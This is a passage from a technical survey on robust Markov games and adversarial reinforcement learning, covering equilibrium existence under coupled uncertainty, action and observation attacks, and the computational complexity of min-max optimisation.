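Roch and Wang (2025) explain in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* that the equality can fail when each player optimizes for its own worst case. An example is matching pennies in which Nature may add any amount between −0.1 and 0.1 to the first player's payoff and subtract it from the second's. The first player can guarantee itself −0.1, while the second can guarantee only that the first gets no more than 0.1. These values differ, but both players flipping fair coins is still an equilibrium, because neither can improve its own worst case by changing strategy alone. A gap between the values rules out an equilibrium only when both players evaluate the same return, and here each evaluates its own worst case.

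According to Roch and Wang, Kardeş and colleagues proved that discounted robust games have stationary equilibria. The proof depends on discounting because it relies on the robust Bellman equation having a single solution. When players instead maximize their long-run average reward, the equation can have many solutions. Roch and Wang construct a two-player average-reward robust game with no stationary equilibrium. They then prove that a stationary equilibrium exists when every state can reach every other under any joint deterministic policy and any transition probabilities in the uncertainty set, and they extend the result to a weaker condition on how the states connect.

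### Uncertainty shared across states

If one unknown quantity, such as the friction of a floor, affects several states, the uncertainty set is no longer rectangular. A pure equilibrium may then not exist, even if the set is compact and convex.

Suppose a robot has to get through one of two doors and has two attempts at the door it picks. On each attempt the left door jams with probability p and the right door with probability 1 − p, where Nature chooses p between 0 and 1. Getting through pays 1, with no discounting. If the robot picks the left door with probability x, the return is

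x(1 − p²) + (1 − x)(1 − (1 − p)²).

This is concave in p, so Nature's best reply is always p = 0 or p = 1, and the robot gets through with probability x or 1 − x. The robot can therefore guarantee at most ½. If Nature commits first, its best choice is p = ½, and the robot gets through with probability ¾. Since ½ and ¾ differ, there is no equilibrium in policies and values of p. Memory cannot help, because the robot picks a door only once.

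The pure equilibrium is missing because the same p applies to the first and second attempts, which are different states. If Nature could set each jamming probability separately, it would set them all to 1, and an equilibrium would exist with value 0. Making the uncertainty set rectangular can thus restore the equilibrium but reduce the guaranteed value to 0.

This drawback can be severe in large problems. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares a ball of transition probabilities with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The ball's share of the rectangular set's volume shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows, so in large problems most of the rectangular set consists of environments whose transition probabilities are far off in many states at once.

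Some games still have a pure equilibrium when the uncertainty set makes state-action pairs share quantities. In *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), Goyal and Grand-Clément let the transition probabilities after every state-action pair be a mixture of r common distributions with fixed weights, and Nature chooses each distribution separately. Nature can then pick the version of each distribution with the lowest continuation value without looking at the policy. The resulting game has an equilibrium with a deterministic policy. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends this to a wider class of compact convex sets. For these sets, letting Nature choose separately for every state-action pair does not change a policy's worst case.

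These results are consistent with a theorem in Grand-Clément's notes. He proves that solving a robust problem state by state gives the right answer for every reward function, discount factor and starting distribution only if the convex hull of the uncertainty set is separate for each state. His reward functions include ones that depend on the next state, whereas Goyal and Grand-Clément use rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The theorem also concerns a solution method, and a game can have an equilibrium that the method does not find.

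One of Grand-Clément's examples has such an equilibrium. Two states share a single parameter p, which nature sets, and the agent cares only about the immediate reward. If the agent is certain to start in a particular state, it should choose the first action there. If it is equally likely to start in either, it should choose the first action in one state and randomise evenly in the other, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.25. Nature can limit it to 0.25 by setting p = ½. The equilibrium depends on the starting distribution, so no calculation that treats the states separately can produce it.

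Whether a game has an equilibrium also has little to do with how hard it is to evaluate a policy. Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a fixed policy against a coupled set can be NP-hard, using a network in which the agent has only one action. The agent earns 1 whenever it visits its starting point, and Nature chooses the movement probabilities to delay its return. The probabilities out of each point must sum to 1, and so must the probabilities into it, which couples the states. With n points, Nature can hold the return to 1/(1 − γⁿ) exactly when some route visits every point once before coming back, and deciding whether such a route exists is NP-hard. Yet this game has an equilibrium, since the agent has only one policy and Nature has a best reply to it. In the game with two doors, checking p = 0 and p = 1 is enough to evaluate any policy, but there is no equilibrium. So Kumar and colleagues'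 finding that the general hardness proof does not apply to balls does not show that games with ball-shaped sets have an equilibrium.

### Uncertain rewards

Coupling across states does not prevent a pure equilibrium if only the rewards are uncertain. Suppose the transition probabilities are fixed and Nature chooses a reward function r from a compact convex set C. As the previous section showed, the return is linear in the occupancy measure μ and in r, and the achievable occupancy measures form a convex set. That set is also compact and does not depend on r, so Sion's theorem gives a saddle point (μ*, r*).

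Let π* be the policy with occupancy measure μ*. Because (μ*, r*) is a saddle point over the occupancy measures of all policies and the reward functions in C, no other policy does better against r*, and no other reward function in C lowers the return of π*. So (π*, r*) is an equilibrium, pure in policy space.

Suppose instead that the robot in the door example visits its chosen door twice, nothing jams, and each visit earns 1 − p on the left or p on the right. The return is then 2[x(1 − p) + (1 − x)p]. If either player chooses ½, the return is 1 whatever the other does, so x = p = ½ is an equilibrium. The same p still applies to several states, but the return now adds rewards instead of multiplying jamming probabilities.

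In 2023, Zeng and colleagues presented the existence of this equilibrium as a new result for policies that set the probability of each action in each state separately. The occupancy argument proves the same result in a few lines. Their proof is longer, but it also covers some neural network policies, for which averaging occupancy measures may not be possible.

They work with the long-run average reward, for which μ(s) is the fraction of time spent in state s. Given two policies π₁ and π₂, they define a path of policies for α between 0 and 1:

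π_α(a|s) = [αμ₁(s)π₁(a|s) + (1 − α)μ₂(s)π₂(a|s)] / [αμ₁(s) + (1 − α)μ₂(s)].

The occupancy measure of π_α is a weighted average of those of π₁ and π₂, as in the previous section. The return of π_α is therefore α times the return of π₁ plus (1 − α) times the return of π₂, so it never falls below the lower of the two. In the example with two rooms, the policy at α = ½ acts correctly in both rooms and earns 1, whereas plain averaging earned 0.5.

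That example also shows why Zeng and colleagues assume that every policy visits every state. Policy A never enters the right room, so for every α below 1 the formula uses policy B's correct action there. At α = 1 the path must end at policy A, which acts wrongly in that room, so the path jumps. If every policy visits every state, the path is continuous.

The minimax theorem requires that the path not depend on the rewards. To see how such paths close the gap between the two values, take two reward functions r₁ and r₂, and a level c such that for each reward function on the line between them, some policy earns more than c. Suppose no policy earned at least c against both r₁ and r₂. Because the return is linear in the rewards, any policy that earns at least c somewhere on the line also does so at r₁ or r₂, and by assumption at only one of them. The policies that earn at least c at a given point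 on the line are connected by paths, so they must all earn it at the same endpoint. That endpoint is r₁ when the point is r₁ and r₂ when the point is r₂, so it must change somewhere along the line. But a policy that earns more than c at one point still earns at least c at nearby points, so nearby points share a policy and therefore an endpoint, and the change cannot happen. Some policy must therefore earn at least c against both. With more reward functions, the policies that earn at least c against several of them at once must also be connected, and a path that works for all rewards ensures this.

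### From policies to network weights

The very wide networks from the previous section also have such paths between any two weight settings, and Zeng and colleagues prove that there too one path works for all rewards. Besides the condition on width, the activation function must be strictly monotone and able to take any real value, as leaky ReLU is. For these networks they obtain

sup_θ min_r J(θ, r) = min_r sup_θ J(θ, r).

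They describe this equality as equivalent to the existence of a Nash equilibrium. That is true for policies, because they form a compact set, but not for unbounded weights, because they may never attain the supremum.

In a one-state example, action *a* gives a reward of 1 and action *b* gives a reward r that Nature chooses between 0 and 0.5. A network with one weight θ picks *a* with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). Both sides of the minimax equality are 1, but a larger θ always gives a higher expected reward, so no θ is a best reply to any r and there is no pure equilibrium in the weights. There is a pure equilibrium in policy space, where the protagonist always picks *a*. Any softmax network can have this problem when the best policy is deterministic, because a softmax with finite weights never gives an action a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

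The equality does guarantee approximate equilibria. If V is the common value, then for any ε > 0 some weights θ guarantee at least V − ε, and Nature has a reward function under which no θ achieves more than V. With these choices, neither player can gain more than ε by switching. For training, that may be nearly as good as an exact equilibrium.

Restricting the weights to a closed, bounded set makes the best choice attainable. In this example, if θ can be at most 5, then θ = 5 and r = 0 form an equilibrium with value 0.993. In larger networks, this restriction can make the proof fail because the path between two permitted weight settings may leave the set.

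## Does concavity in the adversary guarantee a pure equilibrium?

Concavity in the adversary does not guarantee a pure equilibrium. When the loss is concave in the adversary's variable, and the return therefore convex in it, the adversary has an optimal pure strategy, but the protagonist may still have to randomise. Tessler and colleagues show this with a one-state game in which each player chooses one number. They compare two ways of interfering with an action, only one of which guarantees a pure equilibrium.

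### Two ways to interfere with an action

These are the two games from the first section, where a is the protagonist's action and b is the adversary's. In the takeover game, b replaces a with probability α. In the shift game, the environment always executes the blend (1 − α)a + αb. Tessler and colleagues compare this to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot heavier than its model.

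Let actions range from −1 to 1, let the reward be the square of the executed action, and set α = 0.1. With only one state, actions do not affect the future, so analysing a single step is enough.

The return in the takeover game is

J = 0.9a² + 0.1b².

The protagonist controls the first term and the adversary controls the second. The protagonist does best with a = 1 or a = −1 whatever b is, and the adversary does best with b = 0 whatever a is. So (1, 0) is a pure equilibrium, with value 0.9.

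The return in the shift game is

J = (0.9a + 0.1b)².

For a fixed a, J is a parabola in b that opens upwards, so it is convex in b. The table gives the return at the relevant choices.

| | b = −1 | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 1** | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1 |
| **a = −1** | 1 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

If the protagonist commits to a = 1, the adversary responds with b = −1 and the return is 0.64. Committing to a = −1 guarantees the same return, and any action in between guarantees less, so the max-min value over single actions is 0.64. If the adversary commits first, the protagonist plays a = 1 or a = −1, matching the sign of b, and earns (0.9 + 0.1|b|)². The adversary then does best with b = 0, so the min-max value is 0.81. Because the two values differ, the game has no equilibrium in single actions.

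There is no pure equilibrium here because J is convex in a, the protagonist's variable, as well as in b. The protagonist maximises J, so its best replies lie at the two ends of the range of a, and the adversary can counter either end but not both at once.

Now let the protagonist play 1 or −1 with equal chance. The expected return is

½(0.9 + 0.1b)² + ½(−0.9 + 0.1b)² = 0.81 + 0.01b².

This is at least 0.81 for every b, and the adversary's best reply is the single choice b = 0. Against b = 0, no action earns more than 0.81, so the fair coin and b = 0 form an equilibrium. Randomising raises the protagonist's guarantee from 0.64 to 0.81. The coin is one stochastic policy, so this equilibrium is pure in policy space, but the game has no equilibrium in deterministic policies.

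Tessler and colleagues find a min-max value of (1 − α)² and a max-min value of (1 − 2α)² for α up to ½ and 0 above that. The two values differ for every α strictly between 0 and 1. The gap is roughly 2α when the adversary is weak (small α), and it is largest at α = ⅓, where it is also ⅓.

The pair (1, −1) is still a local equilibrium, because the protagonist gains only by jumping to the other end of the range. Training by small steps can therefore settle there, with a return of 0.64.

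### The opposite curvature

The answer is also no if "concave in the adversary" refers to the return rather than the loss. Suppose the reward is −u², where u is the executed action, as in a task where a robot should hold still. Then J = −(0.9a + 0.1b)², which is concave in both variables. If the protagonist commits first, it plays a = 0, the adversary replies with 1 or −1, and the return is −0.01. If the adversary commits first, the protagonist cancels the adversary's action with a = −b/9, and the return is 0. These values differ, so no pure equilibrium exists.

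This time the adversary has to randomise. It holds the return to −0.01 by playing 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the protagonist guarantees the same return by playing a = 0. More generally, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Convex game* states that if a game on the unit square has a continuous payoff that is concave in the maximiser's choice, the maximiser has a pure optimal strategy and the opponent needs to mix at most two choices.

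The difference between these two cases matters to someone who wants a policy to deploy. When the reward is u², the best single action guarantees 0.17 less than the best mixture. When the reward is −u², the best single action guarantees as much as any mixture, even though the game has no pure equilibrium.

### Why the takeover game always has a pure equilibrium

The separation in the takeover game survives in tasks with many states. With v(s′) again the value of continuing from state s′, the payoff of one step from state s is

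(1 − α)[r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)] + α[r(s, b) + γ Σ P(s′|s, b) v(s′)].

The protagonist maximises the first bracket and the adversary minimises the second. Neither's best choice depends on what the other does, so each has a best single action in every state. Tessler and colleagues combine the steps as in Shapley's theorem and prove that the max-min and min-max values over deterministic policies are equal. They assume finitely many states, a compact set of actions, and rewards and transitions that vary continuously with the action.

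The players still affect each other, because v depends on both of them. A protagonist that expects takeovers may avoid a cliff edge that an ordinary learner would walk along, because one bad action there would be fatal. The separation only means that neither player gains by hiding its action within a step.

This argument does not depend on the shape of the reward. With the reward −u², the return of the takeover game is −0.9a² − 0.1b², which is concave in b, and (0, 1) is a pure equilibrium. Convexity in the adversary's variable is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a pure equilibrium.

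In the shift game, the reward and the transition probabilities depend jointly on the two actions, so the one-step problem is a real game that may require a mixed strategy. Tessler and colleagues nevertheless train deterministic networks for both games. They call their method a heuristic for the shift game, where deterministic policies can fall short of the best guaranteed return.

### How much randomness the protagonist needs

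Convexity does limit how complicated the protagonist's mixture has to be. The general result is seventy years older than the shift game. Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley (1949), in *Games with Continuous, Convex Pay-off*, let the maximiser choose x from any set A, while the minimiser chooses y from a compact convex set B of dimension m. The payoff J(x, y) is bounded and, for each x, continuous and convex in y. They prove that:

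- the game has the value V = min_y sup_x J(x, y), and the minimiser can secure it with a single choice y*;
- for any ε > 0, the maximiser can guarantee V − ε with a mixture of at most m + 1 choices;
- if A is compact and J is also continuous in x, some mixture of at most m + 1 choices guarantees exactly V.

In the shift game, the adversary chooses one number, so m = 1 and the bound is two. The protagonist needs two actions, so the example meets the bound.

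The proof is easiest to see in one dimension. At the adversary's best choice, b = 0, the actions a = 1 and a = −1 are both best replies for the protagonist. The slope of the return in b at that point is 0.18 for a = 1 and −0.18 for a = −1, so the equally weighted average of the two returns is flat there. The average is also convex in b, so b = 0 minimizes it.

When the adversary chooses m numbers, each slope becomes a gradient with m entries. Suppose that J is smooth and y* lies inside B, and consider the policies that tie for the best reply to y*. No direction can lower the return of all these policies at once, because otherwise y* would not be the adversary's best choice. The separating hyperplane theorem then implies that some weighted average of their gradients is zero, and by Carathéodory's theorem, m + 1 of the gradients are enough to form that average. Mixing the corresponding policies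 with the same weights gives a return that is convex in y and flat at y*, so the adversary cannot push it below V. Bohnenblust and colleagues cover the cases where J has kinks or y* lies on the edge of B by using planes that touch the graph of J from below.

The protagonist sometimes needs fewer policies. If the adversary's optimal choices form a set of dimension p, the bound falls to m + 1 − p, and it falls by one more if that set lies on the boundary of B. If a one-parameter adversary's only optimal choice is at an end of its range, a single policy is therefore enough and a pure equilibrium exists. The shift game with the reward (u + 1)² is an example, even though its return is just as convex in b as the earlier one. More force is always better for the protagonist, so it plays 1, the adversary plays −1, and neither can improve on the return of 3.24.

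### What the bound covers in reinforcement learning

The set A can be anything, so the theorem allows neural networks of any architecture, even with unbounded weights if an approximate optimum is enough. The restrictive condition is that the objective must be convex in the adversary's variable. An adversary that picks rewards from a compact convex set satisfies this condition, because the return is linear in the rewards. If the rewards depend linearly on m unknown numbers, the protagonist needs at most m + 1 policies. The theorem also covers an adversary that sets the weights over k fixed environments, with one draw per episode. The weights sum to 1, so they have k − 1 dimensions, and k policies are enough.

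The previous section showed that one stochastic policy is enough for uncertain rewards if the protagonist can set its action probabilities freely in every state. If its policy is a network that cannot reproduce the occupancy measure of a mixture, the protagonist may need the mixture itself.

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, prove a similar result for training a model under m constraints. One player picks the model and the other picks a penalty weight for each constraint, and the objective is linear in these weights. Under continuity and compactness conditions, there is an equilibrium in which the first player randomises over at most m + 1 models and the second plays a single set of weights. Their example of a game with no pure equilibrium resembles the shift game. The model player minimises a strictly concave function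 over a rectangle, so it always picks a corner, and every corner violates a constraint.

They also find a small mixture by saving many versions of the model during training, measuring the objective and the constraints for each, and solving a linear program for the best probabilities. In an income-prediction task with four fairness constraints, the program kept 3 of 100 saved models, where the theorem allows up to 5. In an image-recognition task with four kinds of corrupted data, it kept only one. So a game may need fewer models than the theorem allows, and may not need a mixture at all.

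The theorem does not apply to adversaries that set transition probabilities, interfere with actions over many steps, or use neural networks, because the return is not generally convex in their variables. Both players may then need mixed strategies, and there may be no limit to the number of choices they must mix over. Bohnenblust and colleagues mention a continuous game on the unit square, due to David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick, in which each player's only optimal strategy uses every point of the interval.

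### When the adversary falsifies observations

Attacks on observations can rule out an equilibrium for a reason unrelated to curvature. Suppose a vehicle should turn left in state 1 and right in state 2. A correct turn earns 1, and the task ends after one turn. The adversary sees the true state and may report either state to the vehicle. The return from each state is linear in the vehicle's turning probabilities and linear in the adversary's reporting probabilities.

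No pair of policies is an equilibrium from both states. In an equilibrium from state 1, the vehicle must earn 1, because otherwise it would switch to always turning left. The adversary must also be unable to reduce this payoff, so the vehicle has to turn left after either report. The same reasoning from state 2 requires it to turn right after either report.

In an ordinary decision process, some policy is best from every starting state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* proves that such a policy may not exist when an adversary falsifies what the agent sees. It also gives a stochastic policy that no deterministic policy matches in every state.

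*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) extends the problem to teams in which each agent has its own adversary. In its counterexample, two agents earn 1 per step for choosing the same action in state 1 or different actions in state 2. The adversaries can disguise either state as the other. An equilibrium exists for each state taken alone, but one requires the agents always to match and the other always to differ. Han and colleagues conclude that an equilibrium need not exist. *RoMFAC* (2022) also states that an equilibrium may not exist in its multi-agent game with falsified observations.

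Han and colleagues' definition requires the equilibrium conditions to hold from every state. This is stronger than requiring them to hold for the usual return J, which averages over a starting distribution. If their game always starts in state 1, two agents that always match earn the maximum possible return. The adversaries cannot lower it because the agents ignore what they observe, so this is an equilibrium. The vehicle example also has an equilibrium if each state is equally likely at the start. The vehicle turns left or right with equal probability, the adversary always reports state 1, and the value is ½.

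A pure equilibrium exists in any finite game with one agent and a fixed starting distribution if the adversary can disguise every state as every other. Suppose the agent ignores its observations and uses the best single distribution over actions, while the adversary always sends the same report. The adversary cannot lower the return by changing its reports, because the agent ignores them. The agent cannot raise the return, because a policy that depends only on the current report reduces to a single distribution over actions when the report never changes. If the adversary can disguise only some states as others, there may be no report it can send in every state, and then this argument fails.

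Han and colleagues propose replacing the equilibrium with a policy that maximises the worst-case return averaged over the starting states, that is, one that maximises Φ. They prove that such a policy exists in every game with finitely many states and actions, because the return is continuous in the policies and the set of policies is compact. The result guarantees a best policy to commit to, but not a pair of mutual best replies.

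McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, also let the defender commit first, for attacks on states, observations, actions and rewards. They say that neither side would benefit by deviating from the solution. For the defender, this must mean that the attacker can reply to the deviation. In the shift game with single actions, a protagonist at a = 1 would gain by switching to −1 if the adversary stayed at b = −1, but it gains nothing once the adversary replies. Computing the best defence is NP-hard in general, but in many cases they can compute an optimal defence based on the current state in polynomial time.

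### Policy classes that leave out the mixture

An equilibrium can also disappear because the protagonist's policies cannot express the randomness it needs. In the shift game, suppose the policy picks a mean μ between −1 and 1 and adds random noise with mean 0 and a fixed standard deviation σ. If nothing clips the resulting action, the expected return is

(0.9μ + 0.1b)² + 0.81σ².

The noise adds the same amount to the max-min and min-max values, so the gap is still 0.17. The policy is stochastic, but it cannot randomize between two distant actions. If the environment clips actions to the range from −1 to 1 and the policy can also learn σ, a policy with mean 0 and a very large σ nearly always plays −1 or 1, which approximates the fair coin but never exactly matches it.

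In longer tasks, the timing of the protagonist's randomisation also matters. Bowling and Veloso (2011), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, distinguish a stochastic policy, which draws a new action each time it visits a state, from a mixture of policies, which draws one policy at the start and follows it throughout. The m + 1 theorem concerns mixtures of policies.

Suppose the adversary sends a robot into one of two corridors, each with two junctions. The first corridor requires a left turn at both junctions and the second requires a right turn at both. Success pays 1. The robot's sensors cannot tell any of the junctions apart, so it turns left with the same probability p at each. If the adversary picks the first corridor with probability w, the return is

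J = wp² + (1 − w)(1 − p)².

J is linear in w, and the robot chooses p from the convex set [0, 1]. The robot can guarantee at most ¼, by choosing p = ½. If the adversary commits first, it picks w = ½, and the robot earns ½ by always turning left or always turning right. So the game has no equilibrium in stochastic policies of this kind. If the robot instead tosses one coin at the start and turns the same way at both junctions, it guarantees ½. This strategy mixes two policies against a one-parameter adversary, as the theorem allows.

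If the robot could recognise the corridor, it would always succeed, and the game would have an equilibrium with value 1. Shapley's argument requires the robot to choose its action separately in each state. Its limited sensors prevent this, which reduces the value and removes the equilibrium.

Bowling and Veloso prove that restricting players' policies can remove equilibria from stochastic games, even when the restricted set is convex. They mention restrictions caused by sensors that confuse states, broken motors, hardwired safety behaviour and approximations that make learning feasible. In one of their zero-sum examples, both players have policies that maximise their worst-case return, but these policies do not form an equilibrium.

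## How hard is it to compute even a local equilibrium?

Even if an equilibrium exists, a training algorithm still has to find one in a reasonable time. For general smooth objectives, no gradient-based method can do this efficiently in every case, even if it only looks for a point where neither player can improve by following its gradient. Most of the supporting results date from 2026.

### Three tasks

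The most basic task is to decide whether a game has a pure equilibrium. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, prove that this is NP-hard for smooth objectives, even if each player is allowed to fall short of its best payoff by a constant amount. Their example of a game without an equilibrium corresponds to the return J = −(θ − ω)², with θ and ω between 0 and 1. The protagonist raises J by moving toward the adversary, and the adversary lowers it by moving away, so one of them can always gain by moving.

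Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when one certainly exists. If the adversary has no influence on J, any θ that maximises J gives an equilibrium, and such a θ exists when J is continuous and the set of allowed θ is compact. But *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) points out that this game is an ordinary non-convex optimisation problem, for which no efficient method can reliably get close to the global optimum.

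The third task is to find an approximate stationary point, which is a pair (θ*, ω*) such that

∇_θ J(θ*, ω*) · (θ − θ*) ≤ ε for every permitted θ, and
−∇_ω J(θ*, ω*) · (ω − ω*) ≤ ε for every permitted ω.

∇_θ J and ∇_ω J are the gradients of J in each player's variables. The condition means that neither player can gain more than ε by moving towards any other choice, if gains are estimated from the slopes alone. In the example, every pair with θ = ω satisfies it with ε = 0, because both slopes are zero. None of these pairs is an exact local equilibrium, since the adversary gains t² by moving a distance t. Daskalakis and colleagues define an approximate local equilibrium as a pair from which neither player can gain ε or more by moving at most δ, which allows the adversary's tiny gains from small moves. They prove that such pairs always exist if δ is small enough relative to ε and the curvature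 of J, and that finding one is then equivalent to finding an approximate stationary point.

The usual target is a stationary point, where each player's gradient step is either zero or blocked by the edge of its set. An algorithm can check for stationary points from the gradients, and gradient descent-ascent can come to rest only at them. They also always exist when J is smooth and the sets are compact and convex. The proof uses a map that moves θ up its gradient and ω down its gradient, then returns each to the nearest permitted point. Brouwer's theorem states that a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself leaves some point unchanged, and any point that this map leaves unchanged is stationary.

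### PPAD and CLS

NP-hardness suits questions that can have the answer "no". For problems that always have a solution, computer scientists use other complexity classes, and the relevant ones here are PPAD and CLS.

PPAD is the class of problems that translate efficiently into the following one. A network has 2ⁿ points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out, so it consists of separate paths and loops. Given a point where one path starts, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. One must exist, because the given path has to end somewhere. A short program gives the neighbours of any point, but following the path could take about 2ⁿ steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game and finding an approximate Brouwer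 fixed point are both PPAD-complete.

CLS is the same task with extra information, a number at each point that falls along every path. In gradient descent on an ordinary loss, the loss is such a number, because it falls with every sufficiently small step. CLS is contained in PPAD, so PPAD-hardness is a stronger result than CLS-hardness. Nobody has proved that either class contains a problem without a polynomial-time algorithm, but *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan, 2025) cites cryptographic results as evidence that both do.

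The difficulty also depends on the required accuracy ε. Ordinary minimisation needs on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations to reach a stationary point, so moderate accuracy takes little computation. But if ε may be exponentially small, the problem is CLS-complete, even for quadratic polynomials. This is evidence against any algorithm that runs in time polynomial in log(1/ε), which is roughly the number of correct digits. PPAD-hardness with ε only polynomially small is a much stronger result, because it also rules out running times polynomial in 1/ε unless PPAD = P.

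### The 2020 result and its coupled constraints

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-complete when 1/ε and the bounds on slope and curvature are all polynomial in the number of variables d. Their proof requires coupled constraints, where the choices open to one player depend on what the other has chosen.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, explain what the coupling does. Take the return

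J = F(θ) · (ω − θ),

where F assigns a vector to every point. The adversary lowers J by moving in the direction −F(θ). If θ and ω are close, the protagonist raises J by moving in almost the same direction. Constraints that keep the players close together therefore make them act like a single point that follows −F. They come to rest only where that point can go no further, and for some choices of F, finding such a place is PPAD-hard.

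This J is linear in ω, which is the favourable case for the adversary. The difficulty therefore comes from the constraints, and the result left open the case where each player has its own constraint set. This case is normal in robust reinforcement learning, where a limit such as the maximum force does not depend on the protagonist's weights.

### Separate constraints

Bernasconi and Castiglioni settled the question by proving that computing an approximate local equilibrium is PPAD-hard when each player freely chooses d numbers between 0 and 1. A circuit computes the smooth objective J, and 1/ε and the bounds on J, its slopes and its curvature are again polynomial in d.

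Without the coupling, θ need not stay near ω. Hardness proofs for other games often reward one player for imitating the other, but in a zero-sum game this rewards the other player for moving away. The new proof encodes information in the distance between the players. It starts from a circuit of logic gates with feedback loops, in which each wire carries 0, 1 or an undetermined value. Finding values consistent with every gate is PPAD-hard. For each wire, each player controls a block of numbers, and the wire carries 0 if the two blocks are close and 1 if they are far apart. When a gate's output should be 1, the objective switches on a term like F(θ) · (ω − θ). The blocks then either separate, as the gate requires, or stay close at a solution to the hard problem encoded in F. Every stationary point therefore gives a solution to one of two PPAD-hard problems.

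The blocks for a wire also influence later gates, which adds an unwanted term to both players' gradients, equal to an unknown number Δ times twice the distance between them. To cancel it, the construction makes n copies of each block and adds Mᵢ times the squared distance in copy i, with the weights Mᵢ spread evenly from negative to positive. In some copies Mᵢ is close to −Δ, so the gate works as intended. In the others, one player moves toward the other, who moves away in the same direction, so they end up close together by the time they reach the edge of the interval. The total distance over all copies grows only like log n, and so does Δ. The range of the weights grows like n, so with enough copies it always includes −Δ.

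### Exponentially many queries

PPAD-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if PPAD ≠ P. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proved a lower bound without this assumption for algorithms that access J only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points. In the worst case, such an algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in d, even if ε is only polynomially small in d and the algorithm has unlimited computing time between queries. Gradient descent-ascent and its variants are all of this type.

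The earlier proof could not give this bound because its circuit is fully visible, so an algorithm with unlimited time could solve it without any queries. Bernasconi and colleagues add a gate that evaluates a hidden function, and replace the hard problem inside F with a smooth fixed-point problem whose map is also hidden. The bound then follows from a 1989 theorem of Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis that finding a Brouwer fixed point can take exponentially many evaluations.

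### Quadratic objectives

The objectives in these proofs are complicated, but the problem is also hard for simple ones. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves PPAD-hardness for polynomials of degree two, again with ε polynomially small. The result holds even if no variable is squared and each variable appears in at most three terms. It cannot extend to degree one, because the problem is easy for linear objectives.

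The proof first builds the logic gates from a cubic polynomial whose terms have weights 1, δ and δ², with δ small. The heavier terms determine their variables before the lighter ones can affect them, so the gates take their values in the right order. The proof then replaces each cubic term x³ with a quadratic one that contains extra variables. When the extra variables satisfy their stationarity conditions, the slope in x is close to 3x², which is the slope of x³. The final step replaces each square x² with the product of x and a copy of x.

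The remaining terms are products of two different variables, such as the return p₁p₂ of the two-step task. So the kind of term that makes an ordinary decision process non-concave is enough to make a general min-max problem hard, if both players have such products and enough variables.

### One variable per player

With a fixed number of variables, an algorithm can efficiently reach moderate accuracy by checking a fine grid. For one variable per player, about 1/ε² grid points are enough. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos et al., 2026) shows that high accuracy is still hard. For smooth functions on the unit square, finding a stationary point is CLS-hard, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in log(1/ε) is unlikely to exist. The paper also proves that any deterministic algorithm that only queries J and its gradient needs at least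 on the order of 1/√ε queries. Making the error 100 times smaller therefore multiplies this minimum by 10.

The proof represents the paths of the CLS problem as channels in the square. The protagonist moves horizontally and the adversary vertically, and the channels steer them so that they can come to rest only where a path starts or ends. With one variable each, neither player's problem is hard alone, so the hardness comes from their interaction. If either player had two variables, CLS-hardness would already follow from ordinary minimisation, even if the other player had no influence.

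### What concavity in the adversary removes

When each player has its own constraints and the loss is concave in the adversary's variable, so that the return is convex in it, an algorithm can find a stationary point with a number of queries polynomial in d and 1/ε. Li, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Complexity Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Min-Max Optimization*, show that the number of queries still grows at least as fast as 1/ε² when the loss is strongly concave, meaning that its curvature in the adversary's variable is bounded away from zero. Hollender and colleagues prove that the problem is CLS-hard when ε is exponentially small, even for losses that are linear in the adversary's variables.

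Concavity helps because it gives the algorithm a measure of progress. In ordinary minimisation, the loss falls along the path, so the path can never return to an earlier point. In a game, the protagonist's steps raise J and the adversary's lower it. As Daskalakis and colleagues illustrate, the same values can then recur, and the path can close into a loop. But if J is convex in ω, an algorithm can efficiently compute the adversary's best reply to any θ, and with it the worst-case return Φ(θ). It can then improve Φ step by step without cycling. Without convexity, Φ still exists, but evaluating it may require solving a hard optimisation problem.

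The construction with separate constraints would also fail if J had to be convex in the adversary's variables. A copy with a negative weight Mᵢ adds a term to J that is concave in those variables, so the proof could not use such copies, and nothing would cancel a positive Δ.

Team games have a similar boundary. In the simplest kind, each pair of players plays a small game, and each player's payoffs are added up across their games. Teammates share a payoff but randomise independently.

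- One player against one adversary is solvable in polynomial time.
- Two players against one adversary is CLS-complete, as Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, prove. The return is linear in the adversary's probabilities, and an algorithm polynomial in 1/ε exists.
- A team against several adversaries that do not interact with each other is also CLS-complete, by Hollender and colleagues' result.
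- Two players against two interacting adversaries is PPAD-hard even at moderate accuracy, as Bernasconi and colleagues show. The return now contains products of the adversaries' probabilities.

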